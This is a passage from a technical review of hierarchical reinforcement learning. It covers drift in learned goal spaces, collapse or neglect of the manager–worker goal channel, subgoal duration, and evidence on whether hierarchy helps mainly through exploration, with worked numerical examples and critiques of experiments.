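Suppose m = 1 and c = 10, and an ant's leg swings between 0 and 1 at every step while its body moves forward by 0.1. An encoder that outputs the leg's position has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, because the leg is back where it began after ten steps. An encoder that outputs the body's position has a loss of 0.01 + 0 = 0.01. One that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. The loss is therefore lowest for the body's position, which is also the most useful of the three for navigation.

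"Slow" here describes how the vector changes as the agent moves, not how the encoder changes during training. The loss depends only on distances between encodings, so it stays the same if the encoder flips or rotates the whole space. An encoder that replaced every position x with −x between two updates would have the same loss, although every goal vector would now point the wrong way. LESSON updates the encoder and the worker equally often to help the worker keep up with its changing reward, but nothing in the loss keeps the encoder from shifting.

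In theory, LESSON's choice of the slowest-changing features helps exploration. For a goal space with a fixed number of dimensions, these features let a manager that sends random goals spread the agent most widely. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, independent features and a worker that follows its goals optimally. Intuitively, random leg movements already cover every leg position but leave the body near its starting point, so deliberate goals help most when they direct the body.

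In the ant maze, LESSON reached a 100% success rate after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as Nachum and colleagues' method. Its goal space in Ant Push closely resembled the true x and y positions. When Li and colleagues copied LESSON's encoder and worker to a new task and continued training, the agent learned faster than one trained from scratch. These results support the choice of features, but they are weak evidence of stability, because plots of the goal space during training on images show it changing shape as the agent explores. Li and colleagues present this change as the encoder and the policies improving together.

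### Anchoring the parts that already fit

HESS keeps LESSON's loss, with plain distances in place of squared ones, and adds a penalty for moving old encodings:

L_s = mean[λ(s) ‖f(s) − f_old(s)‖],

where f_old is the encoder before the current update. The weight λ(s) is positive for the 30% of stored states that already fit the main loss best, and zero for the rest. A uniform penalty, or a lower learning rate, would also slow the drift, but it would slow learning about newly discovered areas as well. With the selective penalty, the encoder can leave the start of a maze where it is and still rearrange the far end. HESS also trains more often on the states that fit worst, which would otherwise risk disturbing the rest.

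A second measure protects the worker from changes in the encoder. HESS adds the current encoding f(s) to the worker's input. The worker's reward is the negative distance between its goal and that encoding, so the reward remains a fixed function of the worker's inputs. Director's worker is similarly protected because it receives a decoded state instead of a code.

The clearest evidence of stability is a pair of plots from the image-based ant maze. With the penalty, the encodings of states near the start of the maze hardly moved from 250,000 steps to the end of training, whereas without it all the encodings changed greatly. The plots show this drift directly, but they cover only five trajectories in one maze and were compared by eye. The penalty compares each encoder only with the one just before it, so a shift of 0.05 at each of 100 updates could in principle add up to 5 without any single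 update incurring a large penalty. The plots suggest that this did not happen for states near the start.

Removing the penalty, or both the penalty and the extra training on poorly fitting states, lowered success rates more clearly when the agent received images than when it received coordinates. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to better generalisation from coordinates. Anchoring too large a share of the states slightly harmed learning.

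HESS beat LESSON and every other baseline on tasks with sparse rewards, but the anchor accounts for only part of that lead. HESS also has an exploration strategy that prefers rarely visited goals the worker has come close to reaching. When the strategy ignored how close the worker had come, success rates fell sharply because the manager kept choosing goals in dead-end corners. LESSON had no exploration bonus, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of stability.

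Anchoring does not fix another weakness of the loss that HESS and LESSON share. The loss spaces out states up to c steps apart but sets no distance between states more than c steps apart. In the U-shaped maze, the two ends of the corridor stayed fairly close together in the goal space despite the long walk between them.

### Smoothing with a Gaussian process

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a deterministic encoder, which gives one output for each state, adapts poorly to rarely visited states. Their method, HLPS, passes the output of a neural network through a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar states tend to have similar goal vectors. HLPS treats each network output as a noisy measurement of the true goal vector, and the Gaussian process corrects it using the other measurements.

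For example, suppose the network assigns the values 0 and 1 to two neighbouring states. If their true values have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 under the model, and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the corrected values are about 0.23 and 0.73, which halves the gap between them. If the correlation were 0, the corrected values would be 0 and about 0.91. A few learned parameters determine the noise variance and how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

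The loss again compares short and long intervals:

(Δ_f¹ / Δ_f^k) · log(1 + exp(Δ_z¹ − Δ_z^k)).

Here Δ¹ is the distance between the encodings of states one step apart, and Δ^k is the distance between the encodings of states k steps apart. The subscript f marks the network's raw output and z the corrected vector. The loss falls as the encodings of neighbouring states move closer together relative to those of states k steps apart, and it needs no margin.

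HLPS stabilises the relations between states, so a single unusual output cannot pull one state far from its neighbours. The loss has no term that compares the encoder with its earlier versions, so the whole space could still shift gradually. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the resulting goal spaces as stable. They report faster learning and higher final performance than leading hierarchical methods, including in environments with random disturbances, and they transferred trained workers between tasks. These gains could come from less drift or from better handling of noise.

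While the agent is acting, HLPS corrects each encoding using all the states visited so far. The same square can therefore have somewhat different vectors in the goal space depending on the agent's route to it, even after training has ended.

### A map drawn on a moving surface

By 2026, methods were building larger structures on learned goal spaces, which makes drift more harmful. *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) describes ASI, which reuses HESS's two losses unchanged. ASI divides the goal space into square cells and links them in a graph, where each link stores the fewest steps the agent has needed to get from one cell to the other. A standard shortest-path search finds a route to the edge of the explored area, and the manager gives the worker goals along that route. ASI also trains both policies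 to imitate routes in the graph.

If the encoder changes, the cells no longer contain the states that the links describe, so ASI updates the graph along with the encoder during training. Zhang and Xing acknowledge that learned goal spaces "sometimes lack stability" and that this can severely harm training. However, their experiments measure success rates and the share of the maze explored, and their ablations remove the two new components but not the stability loss. The paper shows that a goal space trained with HESS's losses can support a useful map, but not how much the stability loss contributed.

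ASI clearly beat HESS, LESSON and the other baselines in S- and W-shaped ant mazes, averaged over five runs. HRAC uses true x and y positions as goals, so its goal space cannot drift. In a four-room maze, it learned more steadily and a little faster than ASI. Zhang and Xing attribute this to the time ASI needs to learn its goal space and align the policies with it. But HRAC did worse in the more complicated mazes, where it lacked an effective way to explore.

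### Deriving both levels from one representation

Another way to avoid drift is to finish learning the representation before training the policies. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2026) does this with a fixed dataset of past experience and no task reward, so that the agent can handle a new reward function without retraining.

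The method starts from the successor measure M_s^π(s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows policy π. Once it is known, the value of π for any reward function follows by multiplying each state's reward by its expected visits and adding up the results. A hierarchical agent needs the value of a two-part plan: follow a policy π_w until it reaches the subgoal w, then switch to π. Stojanovic and Proutiere prove that the successor measure of this plan is

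M_s^{π_w}(s′) + [M_s^{π_w}(w) / M_w^{π_w}(w)] · [M_w^π(s′) − M_w^{π_w}(s′)].

The first term counts visits as though the agent followed π_w forever. The last bracket replaces the visits after the agent reaches w with the visits π would make from there. The ratio is the discount for the time it takes to reach w. Every quantity in the formula is an ordinary successor measure, so the agent doesn't have to learn a separate model for the manager.

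For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that following π directly from s is worth 6. Subgoal A is three steps away, and π is worth 10 from there. Subgoal B is six steps away, and π is worth 11 from there. If π_w collects no reward along the way, going through A is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, a gain of 1.29, and going through B is worth 0.9⁶ × 11, or about 5.85, a loss of 0.15. The manager should therefore choose A, even though π is worth more from B. HIQL, an earlier hierarchical method for fixed datasets, treats all subgoals as equally many steps away, so it could select B.

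The full algorithm, FBπ-Switch, first learns the representation, then trains the manager to pick subgoals with a high switching advantage, and then trains the worker. The goal space is therefore fixed while the policies train. Stojanovic and Proutiere report that FBπ-Switch improves on non-hierarchical baselines and matches the best hierarchical methods on goal-reaching tasks, while also handling rewards that do not amount to reaching a single state. The formula is exact only for true successor measures, but the agent uses estimates, which they expect to be less reliable over long distances. A fixed dataset also lacks whatever an exploring agent like HESS's would discover later.

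### Does a better goal representation improve control?

All this work assumes that agents perform better when their goal vectors describe the environment more accurately. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* by giving agents a perfect goal code and then damaging it. The agents had no manager and learned from fixed datasets to reach supplied goals in simulated mazes.

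The perfect code lists the shortest-path distance to the goal from each of up to 256 landmarks. In a straight corridor with landmarks at 0, 5 and 10, a goal at position 8 has the code (8, 3, 2). Such a code is known to be sufficient for optimal control, and earlier methods learn to approximate it. Sakib and colleagues computed it exactly from the maze and compared it with the learned version in nine combinations of task and algorithm. They found no clear difference in six, while the perfect code did better in two and worse in one.

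They then added noise. In the most revealing setting, the noise left nearby goals in almost exactly the right order of distance but partly reversed the order of faraway goals (rank correlation −0.41). In a large ant maze, success fell by 6.4 percentage points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. Finally, they replaced the code with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze. The table shows success rates in the same maze for GCIVL, one of the two algorithms, with standard deviations where the comparison above relies on them.

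| Goal input | State input | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned code | Raw | 32.2 ± 8.9 |
| Exact code | Raw | 30.0 ± 8.0 |
| Random code | Raw | 31.9 ± 2.4 |
| Raw coordinates | Raw | 15.7 |
| Raw coordinates | With position features | 71.0 |
| Learned code | With position features | 83.9 |

The position features are sine and cosine waves of the agent's own coordinates, which help the network tell nearby positions apart. Adding a random code to the state had a similar effect, raising success by about 40 points more than adding the same code to the goal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how the agent's current state enters the network. They limit this claim to navigation from coordinates, because the benefit did not carry over to manipulation tasks and they did not test images.

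The goal input still made some difference. All three codes scored about twice as high as raw coordinates, and the learned code added 12.9 points to the position features. But it didn't matter much whether the code described distances correctly. A policy that only has to recognise which goal it has received can apparently use any code that keeps the goals distinct.

A worker in a hierarchy uses the goal space to measure distance as well as to recognize places. In HESS and LESSON, its reward depends on the distance between its goal vector and the encoding of its current state. If each cell's code were 256 random numbers, the codes of any two different cells would be about 22.6 apart, so a worker one step from its goal would earn much the same as one on the far side of the maze. The manager, too, could no longer request a nearby place by choosing a vector close to a familiar one. Sakib and colleagues'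 agents avoided both problems because they were given their goals and their reward depended only on whether they had arrived. Their codes, including the random ones, also stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a shifting code would do.

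## When does the goal channel collapse or get ignored?

Even with a stable goal space, the manager and worker may make no real use of the channel. In the key-and-door task, it can fail in four ways:

- The manager always sends the same goal, and a worker that also earns the task reward learns the whole task by itself.
- The manager sends a new goal at every step and so picks each action, leaving the worker only to translate "left" into a left turn.
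- The manager sends varied and sensible goals, but the worker acts the same way whatever it receives.
- The worker responds to the vector, but only as a private code that is not grounded in any outcome.

The agent may open the door every time in all four cases, so the task score does not tell them apart.

### One option for everything, or a new one at every step

Research on options documented the first two failures early. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that an agent learning its options end to end tends towards one of two trivial solutions: either a single option solves the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step.

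*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) explains the constant switching. Its method adjusts each option's learned stopping probabilities according to the option's advantage, which is the value of continuing minus the value of letting the upper level choose again. A negative advantage makes stopping more likely.

If the upper level always picks the option with the highest estimated value, no option can have a positive advantage. Suppose two options are worth 5.00 and 4.98 in some state. The better one has an advantage of 0, so its stopping probability stays the same. The other has an advantage of −0.02, so its stopping probability rises. As the estimates fluctuate during training, each option sometimes has the lower value, and both probabilities drift upwards. Training on the task reward does not counteract this drift, because an agent that chooses again at every step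 can in theory solve any Markov decision process.

The task reward doesn't require more than one option either, since a single option's policy can cover every state. Murphy describes one remedy, the Interest Option-Critic, which learns where each option can start instead of making every option available everywhere.

In agents with goal vectors, the manager can also dictate every action or send the same goal each time. In HIRO and Director, the manager sets a goal at fixed intervals, which prevents the first problem but not the second.

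### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues countered the drift by adding 0.01 to every advantage. If the best option is worth 5.00, an option worth 4.995 then has an adjusted advantage of +0.005, so its stopping probability falls. The option worth 4.98 still has a negative adjusted advantage of −0.01.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) derives the same kind of margin from a penalty for each switch, called a deliberation cost. Longer options incur this penalty less often. In Atari agents trained without the penalty, the probability of ending an option at each step quickly rose to 100%. An agent trained with it on Amidar, a game set on a grid of paths, kept the same option along each path and ended options mainly at intersections.

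In one version of the method, the Asterix score depended heavily on the size of the cost. It was 1,950 without a cost, 700 with a cost of 0.010, 8,700 with 0.025 and 2,450 with 0.030. Harb and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how large the cost is relative to the values in each game. The cost also does not always prevent trivial stopping rules. *The Termination Critic* (2019) found that Harb and colleagues' agent still tended towards them in a grid of four rooms.

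In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the upper level chooses each option and its length, and a bonus for varied choices discourages it from always choosing a length of one.

However, longer options are not necessarily better. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compares several penalties in the four-room grid. With plain option-critic, options lasted 1.46 steps on average, and the agent took 26.6 steps to reach the goal. A penalty based on duration lengthened the options to 27.3 steps, but the agent then needed 68.7 steps. The best result, 19.1 steps, came from options that lasted only 3.0 steps. That version penalizes stopping an option by the amount its value exceeds that of the best alternative, and applies no penalty when another option is at least as good.

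In the same experiment, plain option-critic stopped an option 17.1 times per episode but switched to a different one only 7.4 times. Similarly, a manager that repeats the same goal at every step is not micromanaging the worker, so a test for micromanagement should count how often the goal changes rather than how often the manager sends one.

### Does learning when to stop help at all?

Liu and Jing (2026) argue in *When Do Options Help?* that these remedies are stopgaps because the drift comes from the training objective. Their proof concerns the rule that the original training approaches, which is to continue the current option only if it is worth more than choosing again. If the upper level and the rule use the same value estimates, the current option cannot be worth more than the best one, so the rule stops it at every step. If the upper level explores but the rule ignores this, the rule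 can keep the current option running when the upper level would have tried another. In the worst case, the resulting losses grow linearly with the length of training.

In one experiment, the agent had to end its current option at every step, which removes all temporal extension. In a version of the four-room task with a cost for every move, going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 963 to 123. The improvement was almost the same with learned stopping, from 963 to 117, so the benefit of extra options did not come from running each one for several steps.

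The benefit of having several options came from redundancy. A typical option had become stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states because it barely explored, but in one version of the task, all eight options were stuck in the same state only 4% of the time. When Liu and Jing restored exploration during training, a single option needed 36.5 steps and eight needed 85.0, so settling on one option would have done no harm in that setting.

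These results don't carry over directly to goal vectors, because one worker network usually serves every goal and may not provide the same redundancy. The proof also covers only stopping rules learned from the task reward alone. Liu and Jing leave open whether a switching cost can be shown to help.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the worker's action. For action A, goal G and state S, it is

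I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | G, S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose the agent is at a fork and the manager sets left or right as the goal equally often. If the worker follows the goal 90% of the time, it goes each way half the time overall, so the entropy of its action, H(A | S), is 1 bit. Once the goal is known, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the goal and the action is therefore about 0.53 bits. If the worker follows the goal only 50% of the time, its action is as uncertain with the goal as without it, and the mutual information is 0.

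The result depends on the manager as well as the worker. If the manager asks for left 99% of the time, the worker that obeys 90% of the time scores only about 0.025 bits. *LangForce* (2026), which studies robots that follow written instructions, gives the general limit. In the notation used here, it is

I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S).

If the state already determines the goal, as it can in the key-and-door task, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the mutual information. In that case, the zero doesn't show that the worker would ignore a different goal.

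An experimenter can resolve this by replacing the manager's goals with random ones in the same states. The table shows the expected result for each failure when it occurs on its own.

| Failure | Information with the manager's goals | Information with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal every time | Zero | Depends on whether the worker has learned to use other goals |
| New goal at every step | Can be high | Can be high |
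| Worker ignores the goal | Zero | Zero |
| Private code | Can be high | Can be high |

The measured mutual information also depends on which states are included. *ReSteer* (2026), another study of robots that follow instructions, found that it was low mostly in the middle of movements such as reaching, where the situation largely determined the action. It was higher near decision points, such as where the robot picks up or places an object. For example, if an agent walks nine steps down a corridor to a fork where the goal determines its turn, the goal carries 1 bit at the fork but only 0.1 bits per step on average.

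Distant goals can also lower the score. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) shows that a future state becomes less informative about the current action when different routes merge before reaching it. If the agent can go round either side of a pillar to reach the key, the goal "key" may not determine its first step. Tests of goals that last many steps should therefore also compare where the agent ends up.

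### Why a private code passes the test

A worker that obeys only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because it reliably does the opposite of what the manager asks. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" doesn't change the mutual information, so the measure cannot determine which label is correct. *ReSteer* therefore treats it as a necessary but not sufficient sign of following instructions. Different instructions can push a robot towards different but equally wrong actions and still produce a high score.

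A private code between manager and worker passes for the same reason. Suppose one manager sends (1, 0) to request a left turn, while another sends (1, 0) to record that the agent has visited the west room. If both workers turn left 90% of the time when they receive (1, 0) and right 90% of the time when they receive the other vector, they get the same score, even though only the first manager's vector represents a result the worker should achieve.

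Telling them apart is a test of grounding, so it needs a rule, fixed before the test, that links each vector to an outcome. HIRO's offsets come with such a rule, so the experimenter can change the goal and check whether the worker moves towards the predicted outcome. If the experimenter instead derives the rule from the worker's behaviour, almost any consistent code will seem to have a meaning. Testing that rule in new situations can show whether the pattern holds there, but not whether training made the vector a goal.

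Training end to end on the task reward does not prevent the manager and worker from developing a private code, which is why FeUdal Networks avoid it. Stanford's 2026 lecture slides, *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result of such training as "a flat policy" and recommend training the lower level to accomplish its goal instead of the original task.

### When a worker paid both rewards disobeys

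Some workers, including the one in FeUdal Networks, receive both a task reward and a goal reward. Suppose turning right gives a task reward of 1 and turning left gives 0, but the manager's goal is to turn left. The goal reward, weighted by α, is +1 for turning left and −1 for turning right.

| Worker's choice | Task reward | Weighted goal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey (left) | 0 | α | α |
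| Disobey (right) | 1 | −α | 1 − α |

The worker follows the goal only if α is greater than 1 − α, so α must exceed 0.5. With α = 0.3, for example, the worker earns a reward of 0.3 for following the goal and 0.7 for ignoring it. It also goes right when the goal is to go right, since both rewards then favor that choice. The goal therefore has no effect at this fork, and the mutual information is zero, although the same worker may follow goals closely where the task reward is equal on both sides.

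The threshold for α rises with the task reward at stake. If going right earned 1 and going left earned −1, α would have to exceed 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues limited Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 and drew α at random between 0 and 1. The worker would earn more by obeying the manager at about half of those α values in the original example, and at none of them in the example with the penalty.

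The calculation makes several simplifications:

- It covers a single step. If the worker had to disobey for ten steps to collect one task reward of 1, it would give up ten goal rewards. Without discounting, obeying would pay 10α and disobeying 1 − 10α, so the threshold would fall to 0.05. If turning right led to many later task rewards, the threshold would rise.
- It assumes that right is the exact opposite of the requested direction. If the two were at right angles, the cosine reward for disobeying would be 0 instead of −1, and α would have to exceed 1.
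- It assumes that the worker knows both payoffs and always picks the larger. A worker in training has only estimates and still explores.
- It keeps the manager's request fixed. FeUdal's manager learns to request directions that led to more reward than expected, so it would probably start asking for right. The two would then agree because the manager had adapted to the worker.

Ignoring the goal can also be useful when the manager sets a bad one, because the worker then earns the task reward. A worker trained only on goal reward, as in HIRO or the standard version of Director, has no such incentive to ignore goals, but it also has no protection against bad ones.

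### How long should a subgoal last?

A manager can send a new goal when the worker reaches the old one or after a fixed number of steps. According to the Stanford slides, errors are more serious when the manager waits for the worker to reach the goal, because an agent that misjudges whether it has finished can get stuck indefinitely. With a fixed interval, a wrong goal lasts only until the next update, but very short intervals leave more of the work to the manager.

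In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) tested different intervals between manager outputs in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that solves puzzles instead of acting in an environment. The network repeatedly updates two hidden states, one slow and one fast, before it gives an answer. Chadha made the slow part a manager that produces a direction of length 1 every P fast steps. A learned projection adds this direction to the fast part's input.

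The training loss also includes an alignment term,

λ(1 − cos(Δz, g)),

for each subgoal, where g is the direction, Δz is the change in the fast state while the subgoal lasts, and λ is a weight similar to α. The tests used ARC and ConceptARC puzzles, which require the solver to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The table shows the error on the training puzzles, without the alignment term, for λ = 0.05. Lower is better.

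| Setting | Training loss |
|---|---|
| No subgoals (baseline) | 1.640 |
| P = 1 | 1.674 |
| P = 2 | 1.638 |
| P = 3, run in the main comparison | 1.544 |
| P = 3, mean of five seeds | 1.595 (standard deviation 0.045) |
| P = 4, mean of five seeds | 1.601 (standard deviation 0.048) |

In the main comparison, every value of P from 3 to 8 gave a loss between 1.544 and 1.590. Chadha concludes that persistence is necessary and that changing subgoals too often does more harm than keeping them too long.

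The repeated runs weaken this conclusion. The best run beat the baseline by 0.096, but the five-seed mean beat it by only 0.045, exactly one standard deviation. The five runs ranged from 1.540 to 1.662, so the worst did worse than the baseline. Chadha reports no spread for the baseline or for P = 1. If the baseline varies as much between seeds as P = 3 does, the difference between its single run and the five-run mean has a standard error of about 0.049, slightly more than the difference itself. The gap between P = 1 and the baseline, 0.034, is also less than one standard deviation. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from persistence but do not establish one.

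The alignment term may also explain the poor result at P = 1. The training loss includes one alignment term per subgoal, so shorter intervals give alignment more total weight. Over 12 steps, P = 1 produces 12 terms and P = 4 produces three. Using λ = 0.05 with P = 1 therefore gives alignment about as much total weight as λ = 0.20 with P = 4, a setting that did worse than the baseline. Reducing λ in proportion to the number of subgoals would separate the effect of persistence from that of the weight.

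With P fixed at 4, the best alignment weight was 0.05. At 0.10 the loss was 1.636, almost the same as the baseline, and weights of 0.20 or more did worse than having no subgoals. Chadha calls this a narrow optimum and suggests that a strong alignment term competes with the task. However, the evidence that 0.10 is worse than 0.05 is weak, since 1.636 is less than one standard deviation above the five-seed mean for 0.05.

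On a separate set of puzzles, the loss was 2.308 with subgoals and 2.316 without, a difference that Chadha treats as secondary evidence.

An ablation tested whether the learned directions mattered, using λ = 0.10, smaller batches and less augmented data. The loss was 1.227 without subgoals, 1.327 with learned subgoals and 1.230 with random directions in their place. Chadha infers that the content of the learned directions caused the harm, since the random version had the same extra connections and alignment term. This is plausible, but each figure comes from one seed. The ablation was also run only at λ = 0.10, where learned subgoals did not help. Random directions at λ = 0.05 would have tested whether learned content produces the apparent benefit there.

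We would also expect the random result if the fast part had learned to ignore its subgoals, because a random direction contains nothing useful about the puzzle. The fast part could ignore learned subgoals too, even with the alignment term. Chadha describes no equivalent of FeUdal's barrier between the worker's gradients and the manager, so the slow part could lower the alignment loss by predicting where the fast state was already heading. Swapping a trained model's subgoals while keeping everything else fixed would show whether the fast part follows them.

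## Do high scores show that the subgoals carry meaning?

A hierarchical agent can solve a task that a flat agent cannot, even when its subgoals do not divide the task into useful steps. This can happen even if every goal vector is grounded and the worker follows it. Suppose the manager in the key-and-door task sends the worker to random squares. The worker walks to each one, and eventually the agent happens to pick up the key and then reach the door. A flat agent that takes random single steps may never do so. The hierarchical agent now has a rewarded episode to learn from and will probably score higher, although the manager's choice of squares did not depend on the key or the door.

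### Four possible benefits

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out which benefits of hierarchy are real. The team included the developers of HIRO. Their puzzle was that a flat policy can be optimal in any fully observed Markov decision process, so in theory a hierarchy adds nothing that a flat policy could not represent. They separated four claims:

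- **Extended training:** each of the manager's decisions covers many steps, so information about a reward reaches earlier decisions in fewer updates.
- **Extended exploration:** the agent keeps to one course for several steps and so covers more ground.
- **Meaningful training:** the value of moving north is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint torques.
- **Meaningful exploration:** random destinations produce more useful variety than random torques.

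Extended exploration, in which an agent keeps each random choice for several steps, tends to take it farther from where it started. If a walker goes left or right at random on each of 100 steps, the standard deviation of its final position is 10 steps, but this rises to about 32 if it keeps each choice for ten steps.

The experiments used a simulated ant in four tasks, which were Ant Maze, Ant Push, and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. Agents trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. HIRO and other hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers fixed the goal space by hand, so each subgoal was a horizontal offset from the ant's position. The subgoals therefore had a stable meaning from the start, but it was unclear whether the manager's choice of subgoals explained the scores.

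### A flat agent with borrowed experience

HIRO's manager normally sends a goal every ten steps and is trained over the same interval. Nachum and colleagues varied the two intervals separately. The training interval mattered most on Ant Maze and Ant Push, where it had to be longer than one step, but lengthening it further brought no consistent gain. Sending goals less often tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made more progress than a flat agent, so temporal extension alone did not explain its lead.

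They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Its training batches contained 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. It had no goal channel and learned directly about joint torques. If HIRO's success depended on learning in terms of subgoals, the shadow agent should have done much worse. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze.

The shadow agent did best with multi-step rewards, a standard technique that adds up the rewards over several steps before using the value function. A reward 30 steps ahead takes 30 successive one-step updates to carry back to the start, but only 10 three-step updates. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also links the benefits of hierarchy to multi-step methods. But a flat agent with multi-step rewards and only its own experience still made almost no progress, so the shadow agent also needed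 HIRO's experience.

The shadow experiment shows that the final policy doesn't need a goal channel, at least on these tasks. The subgoals may still have mattered, because HIRO's manager and worker used them to collect the experience. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat commitment to a subtask as three separate choices, made when collecting data, setting learning targets and deploying the agent. Commitment can help the agent explore during training but restrict what it does once deployed.

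### Exploring without a manager

Nachum and colleagues next replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways to explore.

*Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent to maximize the task reward and another to reach goals. A random process supplies the goals, so no manager learns to choose them. Every few steps, the method selects the goal-reaching agent to act with probability 0.2, and the other agent otherwise. Both agents learn from the same replay buffer.

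*Switching Ensemble* has no goals. It trains five flat agents on the task reward and picks one at random to act for the next few steps.

Explore & Exploit, which uses random goals, performed about as well as the hierarchical agents on every task except the block-pushing maze. Switching Ensemble, which uses no goals, did so on every task except Ant Push. Because at least one of these simpler methods matched the hierarchy on each task, none of the tasks shows a need for well-chosen subgoals. Both methods nearly always did better when they kept the same agent in control for more than one step.

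Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit on these tasks came from better exploration. The evidence is good for these tasks, but the simpler methods also used multi-step rewards and a training frequency that the researchers had found worked well for them. Explore & Exploit also relied on the hand-chosen goal space, and random vectors in a poorly learned goal space might not send the ant anywhere useful.

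The experiments also showed a benefit from giving the manager and worker separate networks, which has nothing to do with what the subgoals mean. Merging the two networks into one with separate outputs made HIRO worse, and a similar merger hurt the two exploration methods. Some of a hierarchical agent's lead may therefore come from this separation. But Stanford's 2026 slides report no conclusive comparison yet between separate policies and a single policy that outputs a subgoal before each action.

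### Changing objectives in NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns, is a much longer test. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained an agent whose manager sends the worker five reward weights instead of a goal state. The researchers chose the five rewards by hand, and the agent earns them for revealing new parts of the map, returning to earlier levels, improving armour, eating, and gaining experience points. The manager also decides how long to keep each set of weights, from 1 to 128 steps. The worker learns to maximise the weighted sum of these rewards.

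A high weight on returning upstairs, for example, can send the agent back to look for a branch it missed. The agent trained for 40 billion steps with five seeds. At first it learned more slowly than the baselines, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher score. It regularly visited two branches of the dungeon, and it found a third, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. Plain PPO, a standard flat method, entered the Gnomish Mines branch in fewer than half of its episodes, probably because it never went back upstairs.

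Matthews and colleagues varied the manager's discount factor while keeping the worker's at 0.999, to test whether the manager's advantage came from long-term reasoning. Changing the manager's discount factor made little difference. Even when it was close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent beat PPO with a discount factor of 0.9995.

This is evidence against the idea that the *manager* has to look further ahead, but the worker could still do so, since its own discount factor gives weight to distant rewards. The worker could also receive the task reward, because the score in these experiments measured the newly revealed map. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out long-term reasoning by the agent as a whole. It also didn't test temporal abstraction directly, which would require a version whose manager had to choose new weights at every step.

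The evidence that the benefits come from exploration is indirect. Adding reward functions generally improved the hierarchical agent but harmed its predecessor, Scalable Option Learning, which could pursue only one reward at a time. In the abstract, the researchers say they determined that the benefits come from exploration, but in the discussion they say only that the benefits "could come from enhanced exploration". The more cautious wording fits the results better because revealing more of the map raises the score by definition, so a high score cannot show whether the agent gathered better training data or just became better at the task.

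The researchers also gave PPO the extra rewards as fixed bonuses. They tried each bonus alone and all of them together, but not all 81 combinations of the settings they considered. Unlike PPO, the hierarchical agent could change its reward weights during an episode. If switching from "go down" to "go back up" at the right moment caused the gain, the manager was dividing the task into useful parts.

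### Hierarchy without exploration

Hierarchical agents often outperform flat ones even when both learn from a fixed dataset. Exploration cannot explain this advantage, since the agents never collect experience. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) studied HIQL, whose manager and worker both learn from a single value function. In a large ant maze, HIQL reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 16% for a flat policy that used the same type of value function.

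Zhou and Kao found two reasons for the gap. When the goal is far away, one action changes the estimated value so little that errors hide the difference. The effect is easier to detect when the target is a nearby subgoal. Recorded actions are also more likely to be good for reaching a state a few steps ahead than a distant goal. Using subgoals only to improve the flat policy's advantage estimates raised its success rate to 55%, so the clearer value signal explained only part of the gap.

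They then built SAW, which trains a temporary worker on nearby states from the dataset. A flat policy learns to copy this worker's actions, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to its final goal. The finished policy receives only the final goal. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard deviations over eight seeds.

| Task | Flat baseline (GCIVL) | HIQL | SAW |
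|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 16 ± 5 | 91 ± 2 | 90 ± 3 |
| Ant maze, giant | 0 ± 0 | 65 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 2 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 |
| Humanoid maze, giant | 0 ± 0 | 12 ± 4 | 35 ± 4 |
| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 42 ± 4 | 38 ± 3 | 63 ± 6 |

On each of the 20 datasets, SAW's average score was at most three points below HIQL's. Subgoals helped during training, but the finished agent didn't need a manager to send them.

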